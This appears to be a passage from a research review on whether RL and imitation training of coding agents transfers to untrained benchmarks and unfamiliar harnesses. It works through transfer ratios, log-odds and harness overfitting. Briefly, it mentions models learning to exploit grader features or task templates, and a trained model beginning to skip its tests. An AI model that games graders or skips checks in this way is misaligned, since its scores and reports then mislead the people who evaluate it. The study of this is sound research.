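Some of those losses have little to do with programming ability. SWE-agent-LM-7B solves 6% of the generation tasks, down from 53% before training, mainly because it wraps its answers in the markup of its training harness, which the grader can't read. Across the three Django tests, 47% of the newly failed tasks failed because of formatting or parsing errors, and the rest because the code was wrong. The model did get better at working as an agent. When Shibaev and colleagues put it in the SWE-agent harness and gave it ten steps per generation task, it solved 25%,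 while the model it started from solved none.

They also trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on each of the three Django tasks separately, by imitating correct answers. Scores on the trained task rose in all six cases, by 5.3 to 23.1 points, but scores on tests the model had not trained for fell in 13 of 18 comparisons. Training on repair raised the smaller model's repair score from 17.8% to 41.0%. Its generation score rose by only 2.8 points and its completion score by 0.3, even though all the methods came from the same codebase.

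DeepSWE-Preview was the only model in the table to improve on more tests than it got worse on. Its developers trained it with RL alone, whereas most of the others learned by imitating recorded attempts. But it also started from a newer model than the others did, Qwen3-32B, so the comparison can't show that RL was the reason it did better.

### The transfer ratio

Dividing the gains makes such results easier to compare:

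transfer ratio = gain on an untrained benchmark ÷ gain on new tasks of the trained kind

A ratio of 1 means that the model improved as much on the untrained work as on the trained work. A ratio of 0 means that it did not improve on the untrained work, and a negative ratio means that training made it worse at that work. For DeepSWE-Preview, the ratio is 4.5 ÷ 19.2, or 0.23, on Django repair, 0.04 on completion, 0.02 on generation and −0.05 on LiveCodeBench. For SWE-agent-LM-32B, which gained the most on SWE-bench, the ratio on repair is −0.22.

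Surge AI, a company that sells training data and environments, ran a similar test on its own product. It trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on a collection of long office tasks. A typical task might take 30 or 40 tool calls across a web browser, a spreadsheet, a calendar and a file system. The model gained 17.3 points on new tasks from the same collection. It also gained 9.6 points on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs across many software tools, and 5.3 on τ²-Bench, in which an agent deals with a user in settings such as airlines and shops. On BFCL-V4, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, it gained 3.5. The transfer ratios, which are these three gains divided by 17.3, are about 0.55, 0.31 and 0.20.

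Toolathlon may have the highest ratio because it is unusually similar to the training collection, which Surge AI calls "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon". The company's later paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), says that Toolathlon inspired the collection and that the two share some tool software. The training data contained no Toolathlon tasks.

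Mehta and colleagues argue that a held-out set from the same collection can't show transfer, because it shares the training set's tools, style of grader and task templates. A model that had learned to exploit those features would score well on it too. The denominator of the ratio therefore measures everything the model learned, including tricks, while the numerator measures what is useful elsewhere.

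### Why percentage points compare badly

A 5-point gain can mean different things on different benchmarks. Going from 10% to 15% means solving 50% more tasks, while going from 90% to 95% halves the remaining failures. Going from 50% to 55% means solving 10% more tasks and failing 10% fewer. Scores on benchmarks with very hard tasks may also barely change until the model reaches some threshold, then rise quickly.

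One alternative is to measure the share of failures that training removed. Another is to use log-odds, the logarithm of score / (1 − score). In the formula behind Epoch AI's index, the rise in a model's log-odds on a benchmark equals the rise in its capability times the benchmark's slope. If the benchmarks had equal slopes, the ratio of log-odds gains would therefore equal the ratio of capability gains. The table shows the results for Mehta and colleagues' figures, which include two software benchmarks and put the held-out gain at 17.5 points.

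| Test | Before | After | Ratio in points | Ratio in share of failures removed | Ratio in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the collection | 10.0% | 27.5% | – | – | – |
| Toolathlon | 22.2% | 31.8% | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8% | 60.1% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| BFCL-V4 | 55.7% | 59.2% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

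τ²-Bench gained almost as much as Toolathlon by share of failures removed, but less than half as much in log-odds, where it also gained less than SWE-bench Pro. None of these scales is the correct one, because slopes differ between benchmarks. Toolathlon gained the most and Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line jobs, gained the least on all three scales, so those conclusions are safer.

The ratio's denominator can also be very uncertain. Surge AI's held-out set has 40 tasks, so the rise from 10.0% to 27.5% means the model solved 11 tasks instead of 4. If the trained model had solved 9, the gain would have been 12.5 points and the ratio for Toolathlon would have been 0.77. Mehta and colleagues trained the model once at this scale and don't claim that any of the gains are statistically significant.

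### Gains outside the trained subject

The two software benchmarks are the most interesting rows in that table because Surge AI's collection contains no software-engineering tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, the model's behavior changed along with its score. It ran a standard test suite in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. Rereading also made up a smaller share of its reading.

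Mehta and colleagues conclude that the office tasks taught ways of working that are also useful in code, such as checking results against the original request. Part of the improvement may simply come from how the reward was designed. For attempts that met fewer than half of a task's criteria, the reward had a minimum that rose when the model made several tool calls, used more than three different tools and finished normally. The training therefore directly rewarded trying and finishing, and an untrained model that often gives up would gain from that on almost any agentic benchmark. The collection also includes terminal work, which is close to some of what a coding agent does.

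An older experiment tested transfer in the opposite direction, from software to other subjects. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, to resolve GitHub issues. The model read the issue and the full text of the relevant files, then wrote its edit in one reply. No tests ran during training. The reward was the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's edit and the human one, or −1 if the model's edit was malformed.

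The trained model reached 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a strong result for its size in February 2025. Wei and colleagues also reported better results on five kinds of task outside the training. The clearest gains were on predicting the inputs of short programs, which rose from 60.5% to 71.6%, and predicting their outputs, which rose from 61.9% to 75.5%. Writing short functions improved from 76.2% to 79.9%. General knowledge barely changed. Wei and colleagues list library use among the improvements, but the model's score on it was the same before and after training.

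Their mathematics result shows how a change in answer format can look like transfer. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 63.2% to 73.7% with a grader that accepted only one format for the final answer, but from 70.9% to 73.7% with a grader that also accepted another common format. So about three-quarters of the 10.5-point gain came from following the answer format, and less than 3 points came from getting more problems right.

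Format also affects the denominator of the transfer ratio, which is the gain on the trained kind of task. When Wei and colleagues gave the untrained model the right files, it fixed 5.4% of the SWE-bench issues, largely because only 12.2% of its edits had the correct format. When they let it try 20 times and threw away malformed edits, it fixed 16.6%. The trained model fixed 34.8%. The gain is therefore 29.4 points over the first baseline and 18.2 over the second, and the transfer ratio to mathematics, with the lenient grader, is 0.10 or 0.15 respectively.

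### A much larger model

The largest model in any of these experiments is Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained it with RL alone on 1,700 tasks that experts had written for Surge AI. The tasks were 1,000 changes to code repositories and 700 command-line jobs, and the model made about one pass through them.

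The model improved on all six outside benchmarks tested, two of which ran in harnesses it had not used in training. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro, from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE (a benchmark of new features, unrelated to the DeepSWE-Preview model), and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-Marathon, where agents spend hours building whole systems, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. Surge AI had collected the training tasks before four of the six benchmarks came out, and the combined gains on those four would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004).

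The baselines for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 are less reliable because they come from public leaderboards. When Mehta and colleagues ran the untrained model on DeepSWE themselves, it scored 26.5%, 4.5 points below the leaderboard figure. They did not run the untrained model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a score 4.5 points above the leaderboard figure would reduce the gain by about a third.

This experiment has no held-out tasks from the training collection, so it has no proper transfer ratio. Using SWE-bench Pro as a stand-in, because it has the same format as the repository tasks, would give a ratio of 4.3 for SWE-Marathon. That figure mostly reflects differences in the size of the two benchmarks and in the model's starting performance. The model was already fairly good at SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks but had solved only one of SWE-Marathon's 20. Training is unlikely to have helped four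 times as much on work unlike the training tasks.

The transcripts suggest why training on only 1,700 tasks helped so widely. Most of the untrained model's failures on DeepSWE were near misses, and the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 listed requirements, it built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. The training reward was the fraction of requested checks that passed, and it fell to zero if the change broke anything that had worked before. This reward strongly favors rereading the request and checking every item, which can help a lot when a model already builds most of a feature.

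Mehta and colleagues picked those examples from tasks that only the trained model solved, so the examples illustrate successes but are weak evidence of how often the habits appear. The experiment is good evidence that skill transfers between different kinds of agentic coding in a large model. But all six benchmarks test coding, so it doesn't show whether the same model would have become any better at planning a budget or reading a contract.

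### Reinforcement learning and imitation

The training method makes a large difference to what carries over to other tasks. The cleanest comparison is in mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same problems in different ways. One copy learned by RL, with a reward for the correct answer. Another learned to imitate worked solutions with correct answers from a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

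Both copies became much better at mathematics, with the average over four tests rising from 27.7% to 53.8% with RL and to 49.8% with imitation. On other work, only the imitation copy got worse. On LiveCodeBench, the RL copy rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, while the imitation copy fell to 21.9%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the RL copy went from 69.2% to 70.0% and the imitation copy fell to 42.3%.

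A plausible reason is that RL strengthens things the model already sometimes writes, while imitation pushes it towards text that another model wrote. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the probabilities of the words the model produces much less than imitation did. On mathematics problems, RL mostly affected words that guide the reasoning, such as "but" and "so", while imitation also affected many words unrelated to the problem.

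The starting model had only learned to predict text, so some of the RL copy's wider gains may come from learning to answer questions at all. On a test of planning, the starting model scored 10.7% and every trained copy scored above 65%. That low starting score also distorts the index they use to summarise transfer, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics. One of the imitation copies has the highest index, +741.5%, though it got worse on two of the four tests in the "other reasoning" group. Its planning score rose more than sixfold, while its gain in mathematics was small. Without the planning test, its index would be about −25%.

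Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, found a smaller gap between the two methods. They turned coding problems into tool-use tasks. One original exercise was to write a program that finds the number closest to K in a sorted list. In the converted task, the agent can't see the list, so it uses a tool that returns one element at a time, choosing which elements to look at before submitting an answer. The agent practises carrying out a procedure through tools and doesn't write any code, so gains on other tool-use tests are gains on tasks more like its training than the name CodeGym suggests.

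RL raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on new tasks of this kind from 30.1% to 81.0%. Its average over six outside tests rose from 42.3% to 49.6%, a transfer ratio of 0.14 (the outside gain divided by the gain on the trained kind of task). The gains were largest on customer service for a simulated shop (13.0 points) and household chores in a text-based world (14.0 points), and smallest on a broad knowledge test (1.2 points).

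Du and colleagues then tried imitation with the same starting model. Copying scripted perfect solutions brought the score on the trained kind of task to 65.6%, but the outside average fell to 41.3%. Copying successful attempts by a stronger model brought the scores to 75.0% and 47.9%, a ratio of 0.12. This second approach kept about three-quarters of RL's outside gain, although they describe imitation as generalising badly. What the model imitates seems to matter a good deal. A scripted solution goes straight to the answer, while another model's attempt probably also contains the exploration and error recovery that an agent needs on unfamiliar tasks.

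This helps to explain the results from JetBrains. Most of the seven models learned from recorded attempts inside one harness with a rigid output format, and the tests used neither that harness nor that format. Surge AI's office-work model also started by imitating 3,000 attempts by a stronger model, then trained with RL on the same 363 tasks. Yet it improved on every outside benchmark. Mehta and colleagues can't say which stage produced the gains.

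### How far the test is from the training

The subject a model trains on also limits where it improves. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 open RL-trained models with the models they started from, on 16 benchmarks of mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy reasoning in fields such as medicine and law. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the subjects they trained on and lost 3.19 points in the others.

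Results varied widely around these averages. One coding model gained 30 points in its own subject and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 in both. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the subject they had trained on, which suggests that the models differ for reasons other than transfer, such as careless training or an unusual output format. Those problems probably also contribute to the average loss outside the trained subject.

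Hu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version, training three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge questions. Training on mathematics also improved the model's code, and training on code improved its mathematics by less. Training on either made the model worse at the knowledge questions. The copy trained on knowledge questions got better at mathematics but worse at knowledge questions, which suggests that subjects such as finance and law have less skill in common with each other than algebra and programming do. The gap between gains inside and outside the trained subject widened with more training.

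Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) report a larger grid of this kind in *To Mix or To Merge*. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by imitation, then trained five copies with RL, each in a single area. The table shows how many points each copy gained or lost in each area, with its trained area in bold.

| RL training | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Contest coding (LiveCodeBench v5) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Instructions (IFEval) | Tool use (BFCL v3) |
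|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | **+21.6** | +3.7 | +15.8 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| Coding | +5.6 | **+9.1** | +3.9 | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| Science | +8.7 | +1.7 | **+11.1** | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Following instructions | +11.8 | +4.9 | +6.9 | **+11.5** | +0.5 |
| Tool use | +1.6 | +7.0 | +3.4 | +1.9 | **+9.1** |

Training on mathematics, coding or science improved scores on the other two, and mathematics training raised the science score more than science training did. Only tool-use training improved tool use, and the transfer ratio from coding to tool use was 0.06. The ratio from tool use to coding was 0.77, but on a newer version of LiveCodeBench it was 0.25, with a gain of only 2.3 points. The coding tasks were contest problems with a single written answer. Repairing a repository requires tools throughout, so training on that kind of coding might carry over better. Even so, these results are a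 reason not to infer that a model that has become a better programmer has also become a better agent.

Transfer within agentic work also depends on how much the new tasks differ from the training tasks. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes agents trained in generated environments whose underlying rules they can't see. The average gain was 0.56 on new environments of the trained types and 0.63 on unseen types of optimisation problem, a transfer ratio of about 1.1. It fell to 0.24 and 0.16, ratios of about 0.4 and 0.3, on two groups of environments that changed the structure of the decisions or restricted how much the agent could probe. This is what one would expect if a skill generalises across some differences between environments but not others.

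Training can also teach a model to depend on something that other environments lack. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others, where they usually improved. An exception was BabyAI, an environment that lists the available actions at every step. Agents trained in it came to rely on the list and got worse at planning ahead. Combining environments may help. In *CrossEnv* (2026), agents trained on tasks that span several environments did better on two outside benchmarks than agents trained in single environments. On τ²-Bench, though, they only matched the untrained model, and the agents trained in single environments did worse than it.

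### What this implies for frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and gains on other tasks did not always grow with size. Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family and found that larger ones gained more in the trained subject without a matching gain elsewhere. In the CodeGym experiments, the average gain on other tasks rose from 2.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model to 7.3 for the 32-billion one, then fell to 4.1 for the 72-billion one, which trained for half as many steps. Size does seem to protect models from losing existing abilities. SWE-agent-LM-7B and SWE-agent-LM-32B were trained on the same kind of data, and only the smaller one lost the ability to give a plain answer.

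We probably can't infer much about frontier models from the losses in these experiments. Developers don't release those models after weeks of training on bug fixes alone, and mixing subjects seems to prevent most of the damage. When Wang and colleagues trained one copy on all five areas together, the areas hardly interfered with one another. That copy did about as well as a merger of the five specialists and took about 64% of the computing time.

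The gains are harder to carry over to larger models. Much of what small models learned was how to finish a task, call tools properly and write an answer the grader could read. These skills are useful everywhere, so they look like general capability, but a frontier model already has them and can't gain from them again. On that reasoning, small-model experiments would overstate transfer at the frontier. The Kimi experiment is some evidence against this, because a trillion-parameter model that already solved 60% of SWE-bench Pro still improved across several kinds of coding from 1,700 tasks. However, Kimi K2.7 Code was some way behind the best closed models, which may have less to gain from more careful checking.

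Large models might also transfer more from one kind of task to another, because they have more knowledge to apply a new habit to. Nobody outside the leading developers can test this, because the test needs a frontier model that has not been trained on some valuable kind of work. Developers now train on nearly every kind they can grade, so one of them would have to leave a kind out on purpose.

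## Whether skills survive a change of harness

Developers train a coding model in one harness or a few, but customers may run it in others, where it can do worse on the same tasks. SWE-agent-LM-7B, one of the models in the JetBrains experiment, failed exercises it had solved before training because it wrapped its answers in the markup of its training harness. How much skill carries over to a new harness seems to depend mainly on whether the model learned by imitation or by RL, and on how many harnesses it trained in.

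### How a model learns its harness

During training, a model interacts with each task only through the harness. The transcript of a successful attempt therefore includes the harness's tool names, history layout and error messages as well as the fix. Because the reward depends only on whether the tests passed, the update reinforces the model's exact editing syntax along with its choice of which file to edit.

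The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model trained in several harnesses, lists three ways a model can overfit to its training harness. In format overfitting, the model gets used to one way of writing tool calls, and many more of its calls cannot be parsed when the format changes. In context-structure overfitting, it relies on the order in which the harness arranges the history. In control-flow overfitting, it relies on the harness's cues for when to reflect and when to stop, and plans badly without them. For example, a model that was always reminded to run the tests before submitting may not learn to do so unprompted. The team gives no figures for any of the three, so it is unclear how often they occur.

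In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between task competence (knowing how to solve a problem) and interface competence (being able to carry out the solution through a particular harness). An agent that finds the right fix but mishandles the shell has task competence without interface competence.

### Imitation in a single harness

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to imitate a larger model's successful attempts. In one test, the model carried out requests by calling functions over several turns. They used three harnesses that differ mainly in how the model writes a call. Before training, the model scored 44.6% when it wrote calls in its built-in format, 33.5% in JSON and 28.2% in Python code.

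A model trained to imitate attempts from the built-in-format harness alone scored 53.8% in that harness, but 0.1% with JSON and 14.2% with Python on the same kind of tasks. Training on attempts from all three harnesses brought the scores to 60.2%, 50.2% and 49.1% respectively, each higher than the score of a model trained on that harness alone.

A further experiment suggests that in such a collapse the model mostly loses its ability to use the interface. Lee and colleagues wrote practice tasks that spell out every step, such as listing a folder and then creating a file named after its first entry, so the model only has to make the calls correctly. Training on real solutions from the JSON and Python harnesses cut the score in the built-in-format harness from 44.6% to 8.5%. Training on the practice tasks alone gave 32.5%. The two together gave 58.8%, almost the same as training on real solutions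 from all three harnesses. So the model had learned to solve the tasks in the other harnesses, and needed only some simple practice to use that knowledge in the built-in-format harness.

A similar loss occurs in repository repair, which none of the four benchmarks in the experiment involves. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises a result from Orchard, an open framework for training agents. Orchard's developers trained one model on recorded attempts from mini-SWE-agent and another on attempts from OpenHands, an open-source coding harness with more tools. On SWE-bench Verified, the models solved 53.5% to 57.9% of tasks in the harness they had trained in, and 19.0% to 28.0% in the other.

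RL seems to do much less damage. Lee and colleagues trained the original Qwen3-4B with RL on medical-records tasks in a single harness, and its score there rose from 36.1% to 59.8%. Its score did not fall in three other harnesses, but the gains were only 0.0, 0.8 and 7.1 points, which gives transfer ratios of 0, 0.03 and 0.30.

### A controlled study with four harnesses

Le and colleagues studied RL in several harnesses at once, on bug fixing. They first trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate successful attempts. They then trained it with RL on 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 SWE-Gym tasks, collected from four harnesses: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They wrote a minimal agent loop as a fifth harness, which the model never saw in training. They tested on SWE-bench Verified.

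Training in several harnesses raises a question that doesn't come up with one. GRPO compares each attempt with others at the same task, and a trainer has to decide whether attempts from different harnesses belong in the same comparison. Le and colleagues tried both options on identical data:

within a harness: advantage = (reward − mean for this task in this harness) ÷ standard deviation for this task in this harness

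across harnesses: advantage = (reward − mean for this task in all harnesses) ÷ standard deviation for this task in all harnesses

Their example is a task that the model always solves in harness A and never solves in harness B. With eight attempts in each, every reward is 1 in A and 0 in B. If advantages are normalized within each harness, all sixteen are zero because every attempt matches its group's mean, and the model learns nothing from the task. If they are normalized across both harnesses, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each attempt in A gets an advantage of +1 and each attempt in B gets −1.

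Pooling therefore uses attempts that would otherwise be wasted. Under the within-harness rule, 55.1% of attempts had an advantage of zero. Under the pooled rule none did, because Le and colleagues kept only tasks with at least one success and one failure across the four harnesses.

The drawback of pooling is that the model doesn't choose its harness. If A has better editing tools, pooling rewards the model for having been in A and strengthens habits that may work only with A's tools. It also discourages everything the model did in B, including sensible steps. Le and colleagues checked for this by training a classifier to guess the harness from the advantage alone. The classifier beat a shuffled-label baseline by 4.48 percentage points when given pooled advantages and by 0.02 when given within-harness advantages. So pooled advantages carry some information about the harness, though not much.

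The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Each model had two attempts per task in the training harnesses and four in the unseen one.

| Model | Aider | OpenHands | Qwen Code | SWE-agent | Mean of the four | Unseen harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.59 | 8.13 | 7.44 | 4.04 | 5.55 | 4.07 |
| Imitation only | 1.97 | 8.53 | 7.44 | 4.85 | 5.70 | 4.01 |
| Imitation, then RL within harnesses | 1.66 | 10.24 | 6.94 | 5.86 | 6.18 | 4.11 |
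| Imitation, then RL across harnesses | 2.70 | 10.34 | 7.44 | 5.35 | 6.46 | 4.73 |

In the training harnesses, RL added 0.48 points with the within-harness rule and 0.77 with the pooled one. In the unseen harness, the gains were about zero with eight attempts per task (−0.03 for the within-harness rule and +0.13 for the pooled one), although the pooled rule seemed to add 0.72 points with four attempts. Neither rule did consistently better when the training was repeated with other random seeds.

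The measurements are too coarse to conclude that the small gains vanish in a new harness. The 95% interval for the pooled rule's gain in the training harnesses runs from 0.03 to 1.52 points, and it includes zero after a correction for five comparisons. In the unseen harness at eight attempts, the interval runs from −0.65 to 0.92, which includes both zero and the 0.77-point gain in the training harnesses. Le and colleagues estimate that at eight attempts they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 to 1.1 points.

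Solve rates varied more with the harness than with the training. The six versions of the model tested, including two controls, averaged a solve rate of 9.27% in OpenHands and 2.14% in Aider, a gap of 7.13 points. The gap between the best and worst versions, averaged over the four training harnesses, was 0.91 points.

The larger gap mostly reflects how well each harness suits a small model, since the untrained model already did 5.5 points better in OpenHands than in Aider. It is not evidence of overfitting. The smaller gap partly reflects how little the model learned. Le and colleagues compared how often the model searched, edited and tested, using a measure that is 0 for identical habits and 1 for completely different ones. Moving the same model between harnesses changed its habits by 0.17 to 0.35, while RL changed them by at most 0.003 within any one harness.

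Several features of the design help explain why the model learned so little. It solved few tasks, so it had few successes to learn from. Le and colleagues collected attempts on 1,008 tasks, but 825 dropped out because the attempts on them either all succeeded or all failed. The model also learned from recorded attempts, so it could not see the results of its new behaviour. Refreshing the recordings once, halfway through, made no detectable difference. No copy of the model trained in just one harness, so the study can't show whether using four helped.

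RL can produce much larger gains when it works. Le and colleagues cite Polar, a system whose developers trained Qwen3.5-4B separately in four harnesses and tested each copy in the harness it was trained in. On SWE-bench Verified, the gains were 22.6 points in Codex, 6.2 in Pi, 4.8 in Claude Code and 0.6 in Qwen Code. The Codex gain is about three times the gap between harnesses that Le and colleagues measured, but Polar's developers didn't test whether it carried over to other harnesses.

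### Training in many harnesses

*OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares training in one harness with training in several, though on everyday office and file tasks rather than coding. It trained a 30-billion-parameter model on jobs such as reading email and updating help-desk tickets, first by imitation and then with RL. One copy trained only in ZeroClaw, a light harness for personal assistants. That copy gained 13.5 points in ZeroClaw, 3.3 in OpenClaw (a more complex relative of ZeroClaw) and 4.6 in Codex.

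The transfer ratios are 0.24 and 0.34. They are higher in log-odds, about 0.51 and 0.65, because the model started from much lower scores in the two unseen harnesses. By either measure, a good part of the improvement carried over. A copy trained in all three harnesses gained 16.0, 9.5 and 20.3 points, so direct practice in Codex helped far more than transfer from ZeroClaw.

The best evidence that variety helps in harnesses a model has never seen comes from Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They divided a harness into five parts: general instructions, tools, tool output format, history handling and overall procedure. They made three versions of each part, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. For example, one version of the tools has clear names such as `execute_bash`, another has related names and adds useless decoy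 tools, and a third has meaningless names.

Bai and colleagues trained on 18 of these harnesses. For any two parts, each of the nine possible pairings of versions appears in exactly two of the 18. The researchers tested on 18 other combinations and on Claude Code. The table shows the results for their larger, 30-billion-parameter model on new tasks like those in training.

| RL training | Original harness | 18 new combinations | Claude Code |
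|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8% | 37.6% |
| In the original harness only | 59.8% | 48.1% | 46.0% |
| In 18 harnesses | 59.6% | 58.6% | 49.6% |

The model trained in one harness scored 11.7 points lower in the new combinations. The model trained in 18 harnesses lost only 1.0 point there and gave up just 0.19 points in the original harness. The new combinations are a fairly easy test, because the second model had already trained with every part in some other arrangement.

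In Claude Code, a harder test, single-harness training still added about 8.5 points to the untrained model's score, while training in 18 harnesses added 12.1. Training in one harness therefore gave about 70% of the gain from training in 18 on these tasks. On PinchBench, a set of research, coding and scheduling jobs, single-harness training lowered the score in Claude Code from 51.5% to 50.3%, while varied training raised it to 59.8%.

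Adding more harnesses did not always help. With the smaller of their two models and a fixed amount of training, Bai and colleagues got better results from the chosen 18 harnesses than from all 243 or from 18 picked at random.

These results are more encouraging than those of Le and colleagues, probably because Bai and colleagues' models learned much more. Those models trained on fresh attempts throughout and could already do a fair share of the tasks. But most of the tasks were not repository repairs, so nobody has yet shown in a well-controlled experiment that varied harnesses make bug-fixing skill portable.

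### What developers do

Developers of coding models already mix these approaches. The AI company Poolside runs RL in the harness it ships to customers, according to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), so the model practises with the tools and message format they will use. To make the model more adaptable, Poolside adds 1.3 billion tokens of recorded attempts from OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent to the imitation stage before RL. These make up about 3% of the 40 billion tokens in one pass through the data. Poolside kept those harnesses' planning steps and history compaction in the recordings. It reports better generalisation in internal tests but gives no numbers.

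The order makes sense because Lee and colleagues found that a model which had learned several harnesses by imitation kept that ability through later RL in just one.

The KwaiKAT Team varies the harness in both imitation and RL training. For imitation, it rewrites tool names, argument conventions and output formats while keeping what the tools do. It also adds faults such as missing libraries and cut-off output, so that the model learns to carry on after an error. For RL, it combines mini-SWE-agent, whose simple record gives a clean training signal, with complex harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands, which are closer to what customers use. The team ran its published benchmarks only in Claude Code, one of the training harnesses, so the scores don't show whether varying the harness worked.

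Le and colleagues report that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was also trained with varied harness configurations. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another agent model, argues that production harnesses are poorly suited to this because their parts are too entangled to vary one at a time. The model's developers instead built small harnesses from interchangeable parts, much as Bai and colleagues did.

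### Fit as a product goal

Dependence on a harness can be reasonable. A customer who buys a coding agent usually gets the model and the harness together, so it makes sense for the developer to tune them to each other. A programmer who works every day in Codex, for example, gains nothing from a model that would do equally well in Aider.

Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model with RL while a stronger model watched its attempts and proposed changes to the harness. When the trained model began to skip its tests, for example, the stronger model changed the tool that prepares a patch so that it ran the related tests automatically. Tang and colleagues kept a change only if it raised the pass rate or the share of attempts usable for training and lowered neither. A separate model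 wrote hints for the training tasks, and Tang and colleagues removed the hints before testing.

The resulting agent scored 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified, against 47.8% for ordinary RL in a plain harness. When Tang and colleagues ran the trained model in the plain harness, it scored 52.8%, so 4.8 points of its 9.8-point lead depended on the new tools. Most of the other 5.0 points probably came from the hints, since a model trained with them in the plain harness scored 52.2%.

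The new tools might simply be better for any model. To check this, Tang and colleagues gave them to the model that had trained in the plain harness, and its score rose by 2.0 points. The difference between the two gains estimates how much training in a harness adds to the benefit of using it:

fit = (gain from the new harness for the model trained in it) − (gain from the new harness for a model not trained in it)

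The difference is 2.8 points (4.8 − 2.0) on SWE-bench Verified and 2.4 points on both SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro. Tang and colleagues trained each version once, and a more capable model might need special tools less, but a gain of two or three points is worth having when rival products differ by about that much.

The argument for fitting a model to its developer's harness is weaker for customers who call the model through its API and run it in their own software. It also weakens whenever the developer changes the harness, since the model has then practised with tools that no longer exist. Bai and colleagues measured a small loss in performance from training in varied harnesses, which suggests that a model could train in many and still do well in the developer's own. But their original harness was simple, and a model may gain more from concentrated practice with special tools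 like those that Tang and colleagues used.

### What a leaderboard of model-harness pairs can show

A leaderboard that lists each model with its harness is a good guide for someone choosing among those exact combinations for similar tasks. It can't show how a model would do in a harness that isn't listed, or how much of a score comes from the model.

In its published comparison, Poolside ran its own models in its own harness and took rival models' scores mostly from their makers' announcements, to avoid handicapping those models with an unfamiliar setup. On SWE-bench Verified, Poolside's smaller model scored 69.9% and a Qwen3.5 model of similar size scored 69.2%. Because the two scores come from different harnesses and settings, the 0.7-point gap does not show which model is better.

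Testing every model in every harness is more informative. Harness-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that Le and colleagues cite, compares pairings this way and records differences in success, efficiency and types of failure. A reader can average the results from such a grid over harnesses to compare models, or over models to compare harnesses, and then use the fit formula to find which models do unusually well in particular harnesses.

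Averages can still hide large reversals. Le and colleagues also tested Seed-Coder-8B, a small open coding model. In their minimal harness it did about as well as the untrained Qwen3-8B, solving 5.0% of tasks to Qwen's 4.1%. In SWE-agent it solved 0.6% to Qwen's 4.0%, and in OpenHands all 1,000 of its attempts ended in a harness error. A grid doesn't show why a model does badly in a particular harness. The model may never have practised there, its context window may be too small, or the software may be unable to read its output.

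The harness with the highest total score is not the best for every task. Lee and colleagues found that, with the same model, weaker harnesses solved some tasks that the strongest one missed. On the medical-record benchmark, these tasks made up 17% of all solved tasks.

Frontier models probably depend less on their harness than the small models used in most of these experiments, since Liu and Han found gaps of mostly under 5 points with 2026 models. Gaps that small can still reorder the top of a leaderboard, and they don't show how a model was trained. Outsiders can test a finished model in an unfamiliar harness, but they need the developer's list of training harnesses to know which ones are unfamiliar.

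## How much of a score comes from leaked answers and faulty tests

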